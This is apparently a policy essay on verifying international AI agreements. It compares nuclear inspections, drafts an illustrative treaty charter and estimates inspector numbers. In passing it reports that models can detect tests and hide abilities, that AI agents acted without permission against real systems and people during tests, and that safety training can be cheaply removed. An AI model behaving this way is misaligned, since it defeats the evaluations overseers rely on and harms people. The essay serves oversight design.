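A training run is the computation that sets a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Regulators measure it in floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic. The EU's extra duties generally begin at 10²⁵ operations, and California's law applies above 10²⁶. Both rely on what developers report. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) finds that neither the EU, the United States nor Britain has set up an independent technical way to check these reports. Software has recognised training from patterns in power use and network traffic with 95% accuracy across ten kinds of model, but researchers have not systematically tested it against operators who disguise their work.

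Newer methods are still in the laboratory. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) uses measurements of the current an Nvidia chip draws during different kinds of work, including training hidden inside declared everyday use. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording all traffic between a data centre and the outside world, but inspectors would still have to work out from the record whether the operator had broken a rule. Special security hardware could confirm how much computing and data a run used, according to *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), but only in data centres that had installed it. By one estimate that Ansari cites, meters built into chips would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread.

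Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, accept that many of the ideal verification tools do not exist yet, but argue that physical access to data centres can often take their place. It seems sensible for an overseer to start with inspectors on site and add instruments as they improve.

Evaluations test what a model can do, such as whether it can break into a network. Outsiders can repeat a developer's tests, but Rost notes that recent models can detect a test and change their behaviour, and that full access to the weights and training records does not solve this problem. An overseer can therefore act at once on a test that finds a dangerous ability, which is strong evidence, but should treat a test that finds none as weak, provisional evidence.

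Incident reporting needs no new technology, but it needs a law that requires it. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute and two developers published accounts of AI agents that had acted without permission against real systems and people during tests. Schwab and colleagues report that the institute counted nineteen such events in ten test runs. The three organisations published voluntarily, since neither the EU's AI Act nor California's law requires developers to report near misses. Neither law provides a way to combine related incidents that are each too small to count alone. An overseer could compare a developer's report with the victim's, much as the ozone secretariat compares one country's exports with another's imports.

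### Where the nuclear comparison fails

The IAEA's inspections depend on a scarce material that inspectors can weigh. The agency decides how much to inspect based on the amount needed for a bomb, such as 8 kg of plutonium, and how quickly a state could use it. In a letter of 30 July 2025, the IAEA (2025) reminded Iran that it aims to detect the diversion of one bomb's worth of highly enriched uranium within a month, so its check of Iran's stock was overdue.

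A trained model is a computer file, so a thief can copy the whole model and leave the original in place. Counting files at the original site would not reveal the theft. A government that stole a copy could skip the training run that inspectors were watching for. Copies are also easy to alter. Gomes cites an experiment in which researchers weakened a model's safety training with ten examples, for less than 20 cents. By 2025 the Hugging Face website hosted more than two million public models, and people can run many of the smaller ones on their own computers, where no cloud company can monitor their use.

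AI has no equivalent of 8 kg either. The usual substitute is a limit on the number of operations used in training, but Koopmanschap and Barten compare four proposals whose limits range from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations, a thousandfold difference. The right limit also keeps falling as methods improve. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) cites an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a limit that was right in 2026 would be 27 times too high by 2029.

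Nuclear inspectors can also settle disputes with measurements that other experts can repeat. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) gives the example of two Soviet missiles that looked the same from outside. A 1987 treaty banned only one of them, and inspectors could tell them apart by their warheads. Researchers have no comparable test that would convince all experts that an AI model is safe.

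An AI overseer would need to count chips instead of uranium, since chips are still physical and hard to make. It would need capability thresholds, meaning levels of ability at which extra duties begin, instead of a threshold based on a bomb's worth of material. It would use the amount of computing only to choose which models to test. Inspectors would also have to check how well companies guard their models, because nobody can take back a copied file. Ansari argues that AI hardware should aim for the same standard as IAEA seals, which reveal tampering with a container but do not prevent it.

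### An illustrative charter

The following charter is the author's illustration, written as a treaty. No government has proposed it, and its numbers are starting points for negotiation.

1. Scope. The agency oversees sites with at least 10,000 H100-equivalents, training runs of at least 10²⁶ operations, and any model that reaches a capability threshold, whatever its size. An annex lists the thresholds, such as the ability to break into a well-defended network without human help.
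2. Start. The treaty takes effect when 20 states have ratified it, including three of the five that host the most AI computing.
3. Members and votes. A Council of 24 governments runs the agency. The ten member states that host the most AI computing have seats, and the other members elect fourteen governments by region. Finding a member in breach takes two-thirds of the votes cast, and the accused government does not vote. Nobody has a veto. Companies may give evidence but not vote.
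4. Questionnaire. By 31 March each year, every government answers numbered questions about its sites, training runs, evaluations and security, and about what it has done on earlier recommendations. It updates its register of chips every three months. The agency publishes a list of unanswered questions.
5. Urgent reports. Governments report a serious incident within 72 hours and a near miss within 30 days. They report within five days when a model crosses a capability threshold. The developer then holds back its release for up to 45 days while the agency's evaluators repeat the tests.
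6. Informants. Anyone may write directly to the agency, with or without a name. Members may not punish people for giving it information, whether true or false, and must offer asylum to informants in danger. The agency reveals a name only with the informant's consent.
7. Routine visits. Inspectors visit every site within the treaty's scope four times a year. The agency's staff choose the dates, give 24 hours' notice and pick the equipment to examine at random.
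8. Short-notice visits. On credible evidence, the director may send inspectors anywhere in a member's territory, and the government must admit them within 24 hours. The Council can stop a visit only in the first 12 hours and only by 18 votes of 24. Refusing a visit is a breach.
9. Confidentiality. Inspectors study weights, code and training data on site and take away only their findings. Operators may cover unrelated equipment. Inspectors may not visit a former employer for three years.
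10. Responses. The agency publishes every breach. If a breach lasts 30 days, members stop selling AI chips to the offender and stop buying AI services from its developers, unless two-thirds of the Council vote to wait. If anyone attacks an inspected site, an annex sets out how inspectors return.
11. Money. Compulsory dues pay for all inspections. Each member deposits a year's dues when it joins.
12. Review. The agency's staff propose new thresholds every year, which take effect after 60 days unless most of the Council objects. Members review the whole treaty every three years, and it stays in force if they cannot agree on changes.
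13. Leaving and closing. A member that leaves gives 12 months' notice, and the chips it bought under the treaty stay open to inspection. Two-thirds of members may end a duty for a type of model that has caused no serious incident for five years. Before the agency closes, its members name who will take over its records, open complaints and duty to protect informants.

If all eligible Council members vote, a finding of breach needs 16 of 23 votes. The elected members would need the votes of at least two host states to reach that number, but no single host state could block a finding.

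### Comparison with published drafts

Others have drafted stricter agreements. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) proposed a worldwide halt to dangerous AI development, drawing on the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties. The draft by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California is much more detailed. It aims to stop anyone from building superintelligence (AI far more capable than people at every mental task) until researchers know how to do so safely.

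| | Illustrative charter | Draft by Scher and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Largest site without monitoring | Just under 10,000 H100-equivalents | 16 H100-equivalents |
| Large training runs | Governments declare them | Members ban runs above 10²⁴ operations |
| Research | No limits | Bans on work that could lead to superintelligence |
| Who decides | 24 governments, by vote | The United States and China at first, by consensus |
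| Short-notice visits | The director orders them | The two governments must agree; at most 20 a year in each country |
| Strongest response | Trade penalties | Military action |
| Leaving | 12 months' notice; chips stay open to inspection | 12 months' notice; the state gives up its chips or disables them |

Scher and colleagues set the limit at 16 chips because someone with an unmonitored cluster that small could reach the banned level only very slowly. Sixteen chips cost about $500,000 in 2025 and, at a realistic speed, would perform 10²² operations in 7.3 days and 10²⁴ in two years. But Scher and colleagues acknowledge that clusters of fewer than 100 chips may be quite difficult to find, so a government could accept the limit without others being able to confirm its compliance. The charter's limit of 10,000 chips is roughly the size of cluster that satellites can detect, and it exempts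 many smaller clusters.

The two texts differ mainly because they are based on different views of the danger. If superintelligence would probably kill everyone and nobody could control it once it existed, testing a finished model would be too late, and banning large training runs would make more sense. The charter assumes that governments will still have time to act after a test finds a dangerous ability. Scher and colleagues reply that even a 10% chance of extinction justifies a halt, but concede that governments do not yet have the will to agree to one.

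The draft's arrangement for short-notice visits looks like a mistake even on its own assumptions. The United States and China must both approve each visit, so either could block one on its own territory. Each country would continue to monitor the other with its own intelligence services, which would help, but satellites cannot show what a chip is doing. The provision for military action is also risky. Inspectors lost track of Iran's uranium after the strikes there, and bombing a data centre would not destroy copies of a model stored elsewhere. The draft does protect informants better than most existing treaties, and the charter takes its offer of asylum from the draft.

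### How many inspectors

Suppose that 60 sites fall within the charter's scope and that five inspectors spend five days on each of the four yearly visits. The work comes to

60 sites × 4 visits × 5 inspectors × 5 days = 6,000 inspector-days

An inspector also has to travel, write reports and train, so might manage 100 days a year in the field. The agency would then need 60 inspectors, one for each site.

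| Change to the assumptions | Inspector-days a year | Inspectors |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6,000 | 60 |
| Only 70 field days for each inspector | 6,000 | 86 |
| Two visits a year | 3,000 | 30 |
| Three inspectors for three days | 2,160 | 22 |
| Two inspectors at every site every day | 43,800 | 438 |
| 335 sites | 33,500 | 335 |
| 1,325 sites | 132,500 | 1,325 |

The last two rows use the low and high ends of a 2023 estimate, cited by Koopmanschap and Barten, of how many data centres of all kinds draw more than 10 megawatts. Most of them probably hold fewer than 10,000 AI chips, but the number that hold at least that many is likely to grow. The total depends far more on the number of sites and whether inspectors are always present at each than on the other assumptions. Scher and colleagues want continuous monitoring and, at first, constant physical access for inspectors, which would require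 a much larger staff.

The IAEA spreads its inspectors more thinly than the charter does. In 2023 they spent more than 14,000 calendar days in the field, on over 3,000 verification activities at more than 1,300 facilities and other locations, according to NEI Magazine. The IAEA reported similar numbers of activities and locations for 2024. The 2023 figures average just under five days per activity and about 11 days a year per location, compared with 25 and 100 in the charter. At the IAEA's average, 11 or 12 inspectors could cover 60 AI sites.

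That would probably be too few, because the IAEA also relies on equipment that an AI agency would lack at first. Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026) reports that in 2025 the IAEA maintained nearly 1,400 cameras, verified more than 24,000 seals and bought over 2,800 satellite images. The IAEA's average also includes many small sites that need little attention.

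Five inspectors for five days seems reasonable for checking a sample of equipment. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), Belfield suggests that inspectors could examine randomly chosen chips or racks, the cabinets that hold them, to see whether anyone had tampered with the monitoring equipment. This would also protect trade secrets. If an operator has tampered with a share f of the racks and inspectors examine n of them, the chance of finding at least one is approximately

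P = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If the operator has tampered with 5% of the racks, a sample of 59 gives a 95% chance of finding at least one of them, and each inspector would have to check two or three racks a day. If the operator has tampered with only 1%, the sample rises to 299, or 12 a day for each inspector, which is probably too many. Quarterly visits would catch widespread cheating but might miss a small amount.

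The sum leaves out the evaluators who would test models, the analysts who would read declarations and satellite images, and the lawyers. Evaluators may be the hardest to hire, since AI companies want the same people. The agency would start slowly, as the IAEA did with full inspections.

### If a state refuses a short-notice visit

Suppose an informant reports that a warehouse in a member state holds 20,000 undeclared H100-equivalents. The director orders a visit, and the government's allies on the Council fail to get the 18 votes needed to stop it. The next day, guards turn the inspectors away.

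The charter handles the legal side well. The refusal is itself a breach. The agency publishes the refusal and orders new satellite images, and trade penalties begin after 30 days unless the Council votes to delay them.

But 30 days is long enough to train a large model. At the speed that Scher and colleagues assume, 20,000 H100-equivalents would perform about 5 × 10²⁵ operations in that time, five times the EU's threshold. The owner could then copy the finished model, wipe the machines and invite the inspectors in. They would find undeclared chips, but perhaps no trace of what the chips had produced. Members should therefore stop selling AI chips to the state on the day it refuses, and keep the 30-day delay only for the ban on its AI services.

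Even then, the penalty would work only against a state that needs to import chips. It would be serious for most countries, because the main manufacturers are in a handful of places. It would affect the United States much less, because its companies design most of the world's AI chips.

### If a model crosses a threshold between reports

Suppose a developer finds in January 2029 that its new model can break into a well-defended network without help. With yearly reports alone, its government might not mention this until March 2030. Under the charter, the agency would know within five days, and its evaluators would test the model before customers could use it.

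This works only if developers test their models. A company that would rather not know the results could put off the tests, so the charter should also set when they happen. Developers could test a model each time the computing used to train it doubles, and again before letting it work unsupervised inside the company. Regular tests would not stop a model from recognising a test and hiding what it can do. Delaying the release would not make the model safe inside the company either, so inspectors would also need to check its containment.

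The draft by Scher and colleagues would intervene earlier, by requiring American and Chinese inspectors to approve any training run above 10²² operations before it began. This is safer, but inspectors would then decide which models companies may build, including many that pose no danger.

Neither text can do much about a model that becomes more capable after its release. New ways of prompting it or connecting it to other software may improve its performance without further training, so there would be no training run to declare. A company can withdraw a model that customers reach through its own servers, but if people have already downloaded the weights, the agency can only warn governments and help them strengthen their defences.

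### If a developer moves to a non-member

A developer that disliked the charter could send its weights and code to a country outside the treaty in an afternoon, and its staff could follow within weeks. The chips would be harder to move unnoticed, because inspectors checking them against the agency's register would see if many were missing. But the charter as drafted would not forbid moving them, since it stops chip sales only to a member in lasting breach. It also needs a ban on chip exports to non-members.

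The developer could rent computing instead. Ansari warns that a customer refused by one cloud company can split its work among several, so members would have to require cloud companies to identify large customers and share what they know. Non-members' cloud companies would not have to do this. The agency might see a large new data centre from space but could not go in.

With such a ban, the charter would probably slow a developer that moved to a small country with few chips. Building a site for 10,000 chips takes time and electricity, and most of the suppliers would be in member states. The developer would also lose customers in member states if they refused to buy from companies that avoid inspection.

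Moving to the United States or China, or staying there if those countries never joined, would be much easier. According to Epoch AI figures that Gomes cites, about three-quarters of the computing power in the world's AI clusters is in the United States and about 15% is in China. If neither country joined, inspectors would have access to at most about a tenth of that computing power and almost none of the leading developers.

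The charter would then fail as an inspection system. The agency could still collect incident reports from victims in member states, test any model on sale there and pass on warnings. Members that make chips or chip-making machines would have some influence over American and Chinese companies, but using it could start a trade war with two countries they depend on.
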